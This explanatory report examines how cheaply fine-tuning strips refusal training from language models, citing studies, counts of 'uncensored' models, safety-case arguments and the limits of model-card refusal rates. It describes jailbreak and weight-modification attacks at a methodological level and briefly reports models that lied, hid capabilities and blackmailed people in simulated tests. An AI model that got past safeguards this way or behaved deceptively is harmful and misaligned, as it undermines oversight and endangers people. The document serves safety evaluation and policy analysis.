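# Which AI safety claims stay credible when safety training can be stripped cheaply

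## What safety training does and who can undo it

A large language model produces text by calculating with an enormous set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which hold everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and change it. Developers usually train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud, and they cite this safety training when they describe a model as safe. But anyone who can change the weights can remove the safety training, sometimes for less than a dollar. Developers who want to make honest safety claims, and customers and regulators who have to judge them, therefore need to know which claims still hold once that training is gone.

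Pre-training is the first stage of training and takes the most computing power. The model learns from huge quantities of text, which give it its knowledge and command of language. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a comparatively small set of examples so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests the developer considers harmful, often by having people rate its answers and then rewarding it for the kind they preferred.

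Refusal training is one of several safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent misuse of a model. It is built into the model's weights. Server-side safeguards run on the provider's computers and include filters on what users send and what the model returns, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and account bans. People using a commercial chatbot encounter both kinds and usually can't tell which one blocked a request. The difference matters for safety claims because someone who copies the weights gets the refusal training but not the server-side safeguards.

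### Why removal costs so little

Refusal training changes what a model does by default. It leaves the knowledge from pre-training largely in place underneath.

The mathematics of fine-tuning helps explain why this layer is so easy to remove. Let θ be the model's weights, and pair each example request xᵢ with the answer aᵢ that the trainer wants. Fine-tuning searches for a change Δθ to the weights that maximizes Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ), which makes the wanted answers as probable as possible. The objective is the same whether those answers are refusals or instructions for a crime, so fine-tuning can remove refusals as well as add them. Removing them probably takes less training data, because the model can already answer the requests and only has to stop refusing.

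Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, largely undid a commercial model's safety training for less than $0.20. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service. Before and after, they gave the model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta had published, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after training on ten examples and to 80.3% after fifty. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become more willing to comply with harmful requests in general. Even fine-tuning on an ordinary, harmless dataset raised the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%.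 The developers had used thousands or millions of data points for safety tuning, while the attack used a hundred or fewer, and Qi and colleagues concluded that such tuning makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did something similar to the largest Llama 2 model, which was the most capable model with publicly available weights when Meta released it. They spent under $200, using a single graphics processor. On their own set of 783 harmful questions, the original model refused 744 and the altered model refused 5. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, rose from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose from 0.82 to 0.83.

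Those last two numbers are the better evidence that refusal is a thin layer, because they show that general ability remained after the refusals were gone. But they measure general ability, not knowledge of dangerous subjects. A model that knows little about a dangerous subject can comply with every question about it and get the answers wrong, which a count of refusals won't detect. These numbers also don't establish how much dangerous knowledge Llama 2 had to begin with, and Lermen and colleagues themselves thought the scope for misusing the models of the time was limited.

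Removing a model's safety training kept getting cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports stripping it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes on one processor, for under $2.50. It estimates that the job took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request, which helps explain the drop (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

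### Three routes to a modified model

How much this matters for a given model depends on who can access its weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a scale of access. It runs from models that only the company can use, through chatbots and paid software interfaces (APIs), to models that anyone may download along with their code and training data. Two points on that scale let outsiders change the model with the developer's permission, and someone who steals the weights can change it without permission.

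**Downloading open weights.** An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published some. There are good reasons to do so: outside researchers can examine the model, developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. A downloaded copy keeps its refusal training until somebody chooses to remove it, but it has no server-side safeguards. Any filters the company runs around its own hosted version don't cover copies on other people's computers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can no longer do with a downloaded copy: monitor its use, set rate limits, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model.

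The developer also cannot take the weights back. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a model from a hosting site is a real obstacle for casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

The Chinese developer Z.ai ran into this limit in August 2026. It considered its new model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it postponed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners, but once it published the weights it could no longer choose who used the model. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's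 safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. The contrast may partly reflect where each company's safeguards are applied, as well as how thoroughly each model was trained, but it still matters to someone choosing between a hosted service and a download.

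**Using a fine-tuning API.** The provider keeps the weights and sells training as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer can use that version but never gets the file. This route can also remove refusal training, as the twenty-cent experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. The other safeguards can stay in force, because the training data and every later request still pass through the provider's machines. The provider can also shut down the altered model or close the account, and it can repair the service for all customers at once.

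Toh and Jain conclude that a provider can detect and revoke this kind of abuse, whereas nobody can do either with open weights. They are right about revocation, but a provider that can look for abuse may still miss it. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, their harmful training examples set off none of the checks that OpenAI had in place in 2023. They told OpenAI before publishing, which gave it a chance to improve those checks that Meta did not have for the copies of Llama 2 already on other people's computers.

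**Stealing the weights.** Someone who steals a model's weights is in roughly the same position as someone who downloads open weights. They have a model with its refusal training intact but no filters around it, and the developer has no technical way to recall the copy. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they say AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

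A stolen model could in some ways be more dangerous than a published one. A developer who plans to publish a model has a reason to prepare it for use without filters, for example by testing it with its refusals removed. The developer of a closed model may have relied on its servers for much of the protection, which a stolen copy would lack. Closed models are also more capable on average. However, a thief may keep the model private, in which case far fewer people would have it.

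### Where things stood in 2026

Bengio and colleagues state that both open-weight and closed models can have safeguards against harmful requests, but that those on open-weight models are much easier to remove.

Closed models are not secure either. Attackers keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model complies with a request it would normally refuse, and Bengio and colleagues report that these still succeed at a high rate. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which take skill to write and which the provider may patch, from models with altered weights, which operate without restrictions by design and which people can share freely. Some developers have started to release models with safety training intended to resist removal, but Bengio and colleagues list how well such measures work in practice among the gaps in the evidence.

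Open-weight models are no longer weak. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent tests. Six months later, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security vulnerabilities, and Axios reported that this beat Anthropic's Fable 5.

### How common removal is

People routinely remove safety training and share the altered models publicly. According to Stokel-Walker, in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" that signal missing safeguards. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the number of models altered in one common way rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026.

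The crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face at the end of February 2026, so the tagged models would be about a quarter of one percent of the site. That small share is little reassurance, because a person who wants an unrestricted version of a particular model needs only one.

Much of the recent growth comes from automation. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks newly altered models from January 2024 to early March 2026. Uploaders produced about 89 a month until a free tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the task had once needed a senior data scientist and now needed a laptop costing about $400.

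The 6,500 tagged entries are not necessarily distinct models. 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which other users had compressed to run on ordinary computers. A raw count therefore overstates the variety available. The copying may also help explain why deletion achieves so little. One account that had published 936 of these copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that other copies of its models remain elsewhere.

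A tag is also an unverified claim by the uploader. Sokhansanj tested a sample by giving unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and, for comparison, to unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. So the tags are broadly accurate, although "uncensored" models still did not comply with every request.

The download count is very weak evidence of harm. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and as Sokhansanj points out, one person who runs a model on several machines may download it several times. Once the model is on a private computer, its developer can't see what anyone asks it. The remaining evidence is anecdotal. WYSU's examples include a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. They also include legitimate uses, such as law enforcement, which may use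 altered models to simulate possible attacks, and researchers who use them in cybersecurity work.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but Stokel-Walker notes that stripping a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean someone designed it for those purposes. In early October 2026, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader remained available to users who accept its conditions.

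10a Labs tried to measure something closer to actual use by examining software built on such models. It classed 25% of 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A language model sorted them in a single pass, no human checked its accuracy, and a published application doesn't show that anyone was harmed. In addition, 41% of the altered models and copies had 3 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop and far less capable than the largest open-weight models. The counts could also understate the risk by missing the people of most concern, since someone planning a serious crime can strip a model at home and has no reason to upload it.

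## Identifying what a safety claim says and against whom

A model's safety depends partly on who uses it. A student who wants help with an essay and a person who wants to remove the model's refusals may start with the same weights, but refusal training has a different effect in each case.

### Default behaviour and security boundaries

For the student, refusal training sets the product's default behaviour. It steers ordinary users, including careless ones, away from harmful answers they mostly weren't seeking. For the other person, it would have to be a security boundary, a barrier meant to hold against someone trying to get through it. That person may have plenty of time and skill and, if they have the weights, complete access to the model.

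In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar credit this kind of training with making chatbots fit for public use. Earlier language models tended to repeat offensive stereotypes, and Meta withdrew one, Galactica, within days of launching it. But they consider the training pointless against anyone with coding skills or even a small budget, who can remove it or pay someone else to do so.

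The two jobs also need different evidence. A chatbot that complies with 1% of harmful requests may be a decent product, but a determined person can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Someone who holds the weights doesn't need to keep asking, since a little fine-tuning raises the chance of success for every request at once.

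Evidence about default behaviour is easily mistaken for evidence about a security boundary. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a "Safety Index" in December. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and one of its five component tests uses common adversarial techniques. To simulate "how a motivated actor could engage with each model", the firm runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, which is fair because a downloaded copy has none. However, it leaves the refusal training in place because the index measures refusals, and a motivated actor with the weights could remove that training.

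The largest Llama 2 chat model, for example, originally had a refusal rate of 95%, which would look excellent in a ranking, but cheap fine-tuning removed nearly all of those refusals. A company choosing a model for its customer-service chatbot could reasonably have relied on the original rate. But that rate would have been almost useless to someone deciding whether to publish the weights, because a model that started at 60% would probably have had a similar refusal rate after fine-tuning.

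### Six kinds of claim

"Safe" can stand for at least six different claims about a model, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *The model behaves well by default.* This covers people who use the model as the developer supplied it and aren't trying to get round anything.
2. *Its safeguards withstand a stated attacker.* The developer has to say how much money, time and skill the attacker has, and whether they can change the model or only send it prompts. FAR.AI, a research organisation, puts a price on this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what it would cost to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.
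3. *It lacks the dangerous capability even without safeguards.* *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, treats what a model knows and what it is willing to hand over as separate questions. This claim is only about what it knows and can do.
4. *It adds little to what is already available.* The model could help someone do harm, but search engines, textbooks or other models already offer about as much help.
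5. *The developer can protect the weights against a stated class of thief.* A company might expect to keep out ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service.
6. *The unmodified model will not itself act against its users.* Here the danger comes from the model rather than from a person misusing it. It might deceive the people it works for, for example, or sabotage a task.

The table shows how each of the three ways of getting a modifiable model affects these claims. A claim "holds" if the access doesn't undermine it, "weakens" if it needs new evidence or covers fewer cases, and "lapses" if the access removes what it depended on.

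| Claim | Anyone can download the weights | Customers use a fine-tuning API | A thief has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well by default | Weakens: people who run the original file get the behaviour the developer tested, but altered copies circulate beside it. | Weakens: even training on harmless data can make a customer's version refuse less. | Lapses: the thief decides how the copy behaves. |
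| Its safeguards withstand a stated attacker | Lapses for anyone who can alter the weights, unless the developer has shown that the safeguards survive such changes. | Weakens: filters, monitoring and bans still work, but the attacker can now train the model as well as prompt it. | Lapses: the filters stay behind on the provider's computers, and the thief can train the refusals away. |
| It lacks the dangerous capability even without safeguards | Holds at first and may weaken: removing refusals adds no knowledge, but further training or better tools could, and the developer can't recall the file. | Holds: the provider can retest as methods improve and withdraw the service if the result changes. | Holds at first and may weaken: a well-funded thief could train new skills into the model. |
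| It adds little to what is already available | Holds if the developer made the comparison with safeguards removed, because an attacker would use that version. | Holds if the comparison included fine-tuned versions, which customers can make for themselves. | Weakens: companies tend to keep their strongest models closed, so a stolen one is more likely to exceed what people can already get. |
| The developer can protect the weights against a stated class of thief | Lapses: the developer has given the weights to everyone. | Holds: customers train and use the model without receiving the file. | Lapses if the thief belongs to the stated class; a theft by someone more capable doesn't contradict the claim. |
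| The unmodified model will not itself act against its users | Holds for the exact file the developer tested and lapses for altered copies. | Weakens: each customer's version has new weights, which somebody would have to test again. | Lapses once the thief changes the copy, because nobody has tested the result. |

For a closed model, a claim about safeguards is no stronger than the company's protection of the weights against theft. Suppose a company shows that its filters would stop a well-funded criminal group, but its weight protection would stop only amateurs. The group could then steal the weights and run the model without the filters.

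The claim that a model won't act against its users covers only the weights that the developer tested. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and a test of the original doesn't settle how the new one behaves. Fine-tuning on just ten examples undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. That experiment measured refusals rather than deception or sabotage, but it gives some reason to doubt that other good behaviour would survive fine-tuning unchanged. People can also change the weights without meaning to alter the model's behaviour. Many download compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely and so differ slightly from the version that the developer tested.

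Even for the original weights, the evidence comes from somewhat artificial situations. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes advanced models that lied, hid their capabilities and blackmailed people in simulated scenarios. Researchers typically gave a model a goal and then introduced conflicting instructions or a threat of shutdown. A developer who uses such tests to reassure customers has to argue that the results carry over to ordinary use. If a customer has fine-tuned the model, the developer also has to argue that results from the original weights apply to the new ones.

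### Safety cases and their assumptions

A developer will usually need to combine several of these claims in one argument. Engineers in other industries write this up as a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy "in a given way". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

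The phrase "in a given way" in that definition limits what a safety case covers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise ties a safety case to a particular training or deployment context. A safety case for a chatbot with filters and account bans therefore doesn't carry over if the company later publishes the same model's weights.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer might make such a case for catastrophic risks, such as harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer first describes the whole system and where it will run, and lists the outcomes it has to rule out. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example, that the weights are secure from human actors and that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. Finally, it argues that the AI systems, separately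 and together, are unlikely to cause any of the listed outcomes, where "unlikely" might mean a probability below 0.1% over the deployment period.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four types, which they explain by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

- *Inability:* the robber is an infant. The AI couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction.
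- *Control:* the robber is in jail. The AI might be capable of the harm, but monitoring, filters or isolation prevent it.
- *Trustworthiness:* the robber doesn't steal. The AI could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developer intended.
- *Deference:* the head of the security service says that the diamond is secure. AI advisers at least as reliable as human experts judge the system to be safe.

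Control and trustworthiness arguments both depend on nobody tampering with the weights, and Clymer and colleagues list secured weights as a prerequisite for each. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's controls, or train a trustworthy model to cause harm. Deference arguments are also vulnerable, because the AI advisers must themselves be trustworthy and their verdict on one set of weights needn't apply to a modified set. Only inability arguments can still hold after modification, and only if the developer has tested fine-tuned versions and can show that the model falls far enough short of the dangerous capability that later improvements won't close the gap.

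An example rule from Clymer and colleagues shows the dependence. Under this rule, an AI system is likely to be safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions on the server well enough. Publishing the weights makes them insecure, so the second condition fails however good the monitoring is. The rule can then support a safety claim only if the system cannot replicate by itself.

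This is a problem for developers of open-weight models because inability arguments stop working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate the tests behind these arguments as potentially strong evidence, but weak at covering very capable systems. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) found that developers relied largely on inability arguments at the time. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability and control arguments will both eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, and that developers will then have to rely on trustworthiness. Developers who have published the weights can't do that. Z.ai arguably reached this point with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It had delayed publication because of the model's hacking ability, so it could hardly claim inability in that area, and once the weights were out it could no longer rely on control or trustworthiness.

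Such a developer might still argue that the model adds little to what is already available. None of the four types quite covers this claim, but Clymer and colleagues' definition of causing a catastrophe allows for it, because AI systems count as the cause only if the event would have been unlikely without their direct involvement.

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for AI start too late. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that passing the final tests is only part of the case. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin with early design choices, such as changes to training that limit knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, and to continue until the system is retired. AISI thinks a full case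 should also cover the developer's safety culture and whether its staff have the right training.

Their criticism applies especially to open-weight models, because the developer controls the training but not what happens after release. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke approval if it doesn't. Once weights are published, revoking approval might stop the next release but would not affect the copies already in circulation.

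### What refusal training is still worth

Refusal training thus contributes little to a safety case for an open-weight model against a capable attacker. It still contributes a good deal when the claim concerns other users, since most users never remove it. Narayanan and colleagues point out that ordinary people use finished products and have neither the time nor the expertise to install a model and modify it.

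The download figures are consistent with this. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tracked 43.1 million downloads by September 2025 across all 8,608 repositories of modified models it identified. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, but models hosted by other companies show a similar pattern. OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many such models, offered 529 in October 2025, and only one was uncensored.

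A model should also refuse some requests whatever the user plans to do with the result. *AI safety is not a model property* gives AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an example, though the essay otherwise argues against judging safety from the model alone.

Refusals can also be useful against people with bad intentions, even if a determined attacker will get past them. A cost of $300 won't stop an organised group, but it may well put off someone acting on impulse. On a hosted service, refusals that are harder to bypass also make attackers easier to notice, because they need more attempts. Clymer and colleagues suspect that failed jailbreaks are easier to detect than successful ones, and suggest locking users out for longer after each failure.

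With open weights, the cost argument is weaker because one person can pay for the removal and share the stripped model with others. Yet inconvenience seems to have held some people back. 10a Labs found that new applications built on stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began months before the free removal tool appeared, around when a popular catalogue of ready-to-run models matured. 10a Labs concludes that the growth in applications was more closely related to how easy the models were to run than to how many existed.

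## Reading the refusal rates on a model card

Developers often use a model card, the document that accompanies a model and describes its abilities, tests and limits, to report how well refusal training works. They usually give a refusal rate, the share of a given set of harmful requests that the model declined. Even an accurate refusal rate can be almost no guide to what an attacker could get from the model.

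A model card could truthfully report a refusal rate of nearly 100%, based on direct requests alone, for either of two large Chinese open-weight models that FAR.AI tested in 2026. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% under one simple adversarial condition. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) had found in May that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request, but that adversarial attempts succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

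### How a test produces the number

A tester collects n harmful requests, sends them to the model and has a person or a program grade the answers. If xᵢ is a request, yᵢ is the model's answer, and the grader g gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, the refusal rate is

R = (1/n) Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ).

The tester chooses the requests and the grader. The answers also depend on the choice of test conditions and model version.

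A model's refusal rate can depend as much on the wording of the requests as on their subject. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) asked four leading models of the time about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be useful for weapons. The models almost never refused. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone planning an attack might ask, and kept the 39 that an automatic classifier labelled unsafe. Three of the models complied with only 10% to 15% of these, and GPT-4o with 50%. For any of those three, a tester could have reported a refusal rate near zero or near 90% on the same branch of chemistry.

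Thirty-nine questions is also a small sample. If a model refused all of them, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 7.4% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 0.074). Larger tests can give a much lower upper limit. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, describes a chat test with 16,458 graded answers per model. For a model that refused everything in that test, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.02%. But the calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what people will ask, which is not true of any test set.

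The subjects of the test requests probably explain some of the disagreement over DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, gave the model 84.42 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests, whereas FAR.AI found that it blocked every harmful request in its own test. Ubicloud used two public benchmarks that cover a broad range of harms. FAR.AI concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, which a developer is likely to have trained the model hardest to refuse. The two also graded answers differently, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the requests.

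Graders disagree about what counts as a refusal. The instructions in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) treat any answer to an unsafe request as a violation unless the model clearly refuses. If a model is asked how to make a nerve agent and replies with a paragraph on the history of chemical weapons treaties, it fails under those instructions. A grader that looks for usable help would pass it, and might also pass a model that tried to comply but got the chemistry wrong.

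Most graders are now language models, and their mistakes matter most when the true compliance rate is low. If a model complies with 0.3% of requests, and the grader catches every case but also mislabels 1% of refusals as compliance, the measured compliance rate will be about 1.3%, and more than three-quarters of that will be grading error. Rates this small are hard to interpret unless a person has read the answers that the grader flagged.

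In other cases the choice of grader barely matters. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a test of an earlier model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, against disguised harmful requests. Two automatic graders assessed the same 60 answers, and one passed 3 while the other passed 4. AVID also records a test that tried to provoke toxic language, in which the same model passed 23 out of 25. The model's score rose from about 5% to 92% mostly because the test was different.

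Refusal rates measured in one language may not hold in others. All 88 tasks in *K2-Horizon*'s chat test are in English. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI was measuring political censorship, not refusal of dangerous requests, but its result shows that a model's willingness to answer can depend on the language.

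Another condition is whether the model is answering a question or carrying out a task. Many models now work as agents, using software tools over many steps with little supervision. A model that declines to explain an attack in a chat may still help build one when the work arrives as a series of programming steps. CAISI, working with Britain's AISI, found that when Kimi K3 worked as an agent, its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. K2-Horizon's developers tested agent behaviour separately, with 311 tasks in which the model operated a browser, wrote code or handled files. Some tasks contained openly malicious requests, while others hid instructions in material the model would read or escalated over several rounds.

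Readers also need to know which version the tester used. When AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the comparison was informative about capability but not about what an ordinary customer could obtain. Anzen Research, an auditing group, tested Kimi K3 in two configurations, one with less filtering upstream of the model. This is a sensible precaution with open-weight models, because if a company's filter caused some of the refusals in a test, a downloaded copy will refuse less than the published figure suggests.

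Models with similar names can behave differently too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot says it also reduced the model's hacking ability. CAISI's finding about Kimi K3 and FAR.AI's about K3.1 Pro therefore don't contradict each other, and neither can replace a test of the other model.

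### When an attacker can keep trying

If each attempt on Kimi K3.1 Pro had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

The chance of getting at least one non-refusal would pass 50% at the 231st attempt and reach 95% after about a thousand. A program could send that many requests in an afternoon.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. Some requests are more likely to get through than others, and readers can't tell from the average how much they vary. If every request has the same chance p = 0.3% of succeeding on each attempt, sending any one of them 200 times will succeed at least once 45% of the time. The average is also 0.3% if 3 requests in 1,000 always work and the other 997 never do, but then sending a randomly chosen request 200 times succeeds only 0.3% of the time. Because 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ is concave in p,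 any variation between requests lowers the average chance of success. So 45% is the upper limit for someone who picks one request at random and only repeats it.

Few determined people would keep sending the same request. They would read the refusals, reword the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or look up what had worked for others, all of which make a later attempt more likely to succeed than the first. In FAR.AI's results, a different approach reached 99.4% compliance. At that rate an attacker would rarely need a second attempt, and the calculation based on 0.3% no longer applies.

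All of this arithmetic assumes that the model still has its refusal training. It doesn't apply to someone who can change the weights, because they can remove that training cheaply.

Adversarial tests on a model card are better evidence than direct requests because the tester is trying to get past the model's refusals, but the results depend heavily on which attacks the tester chose. Ubicloud scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 93.5 out of 100 for resisting a published set of jailbreaks. FAR.AI's attacks on the same model nearly always worked, and Struppek and colleagues report that the model kept almost all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding while complying. A good score shows that the attacks tested mostly failed, but better attacks might still work.

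### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI propose that companies publish two sets of results for each model. The first would come from a version without "mitigations", their term for refusal training, filters and similar measures, and would show what the model can do for someone who has got past them. The second would show how often the version people actually use refuses. They also want companies to report how hard it is to get past the mitigations by jailbreaking, using a fine-tuning API or changing the weights.

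Developers often train a model for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so a version without mitigations may not exist. The developer then has to make one, called a helpful-only model, which should at least comply with every request it is able to help with. Bowen and colleagues did this with models from the open-weight Llama 3 family. The altered models refused far less and kept their accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions, so in this case they retained the relevant knowledge as well as general ability.

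The review of what companies had published covers models from 2024. The table adds two open models released in 2026, Kimi K3 and K2-Horizon.

| Model | Weights | Version tested | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (2024) | Closed | Before and after mitigations | Scores for both versions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, with a description of the methods |
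| Anthropic Claude 3 and 3.5 (2024) | Closed | Before | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set capability thresholds, without saying how often that version refused |
| Google Gemini 1.5 (2024) | Closed | After | A statement that the model refused more often than earlier ones, without a rate |
| Meta Llama 3.1 (2024) | Open | Unclear | One sentence on weapons risks, which reported no meaningful uplift for malicious users, and cyber tests "without guardrails" in which the models still refused |
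| Alibaba Qwen2 (2024) | Open | After | Low compliance rates for requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Open | None | No safety evaluation on the model card |
| Moonshot AI Kimi K3 (2026) | Open | None | No safety evaluation on the model card or in the launch post |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | Open | Released models | Results from 88 chat tasks and 311 agent tasks, including adversarial ones |

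Among the 2024 models, only o1 came with both results that Bowen and colleagues ask for. The open-weight developers reported least, although their models most needed testing without mitigations. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have since released newer models, and the 2024 entries don't show what the newer models' cards contain. Open-weight developers can do more, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it fine-tuned its own gpt-oss model for harmful tasks and tested the result before publishing the weights.

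Kimi K3 is a more recent example of how little safety information a card may contain. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, compares the model with its rivals on more than forty benchmarks but has no safety section and gives no refusal rate for Kimi K3. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), lists some limitations, including a tendency to make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Moonshot published a technical report separately, but many people who download a model will read only its card.

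Independent testers could fill such gaps, but for closed models they mostly haven't, because companies rarely give outsiders a version without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the British government's institute had mainly tested versions with safeguards. Open weights remove this obstacle, since anyone with enough computing power can make and test a helpful-only version.

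Bowen and colleagues also show how the two results work together. They compared four models' chemistry scores with the share of dangerous requests each one complied with:

| Model | Chemistry score | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

On refusals alone, o1 looks about as safe as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If a chemistry score above 60% is treated as unacceptably dangerous, Claude and Gemini score below the threshold, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that they might be safe even with open weights. o1 scores above it, so OpenAI could offer it as a hosted service but would have to guard the weights and watch for malicious fine-tuning. GPT-4o also scores above it and complied with half the requests, so it would need stronger safeguards before any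 release.

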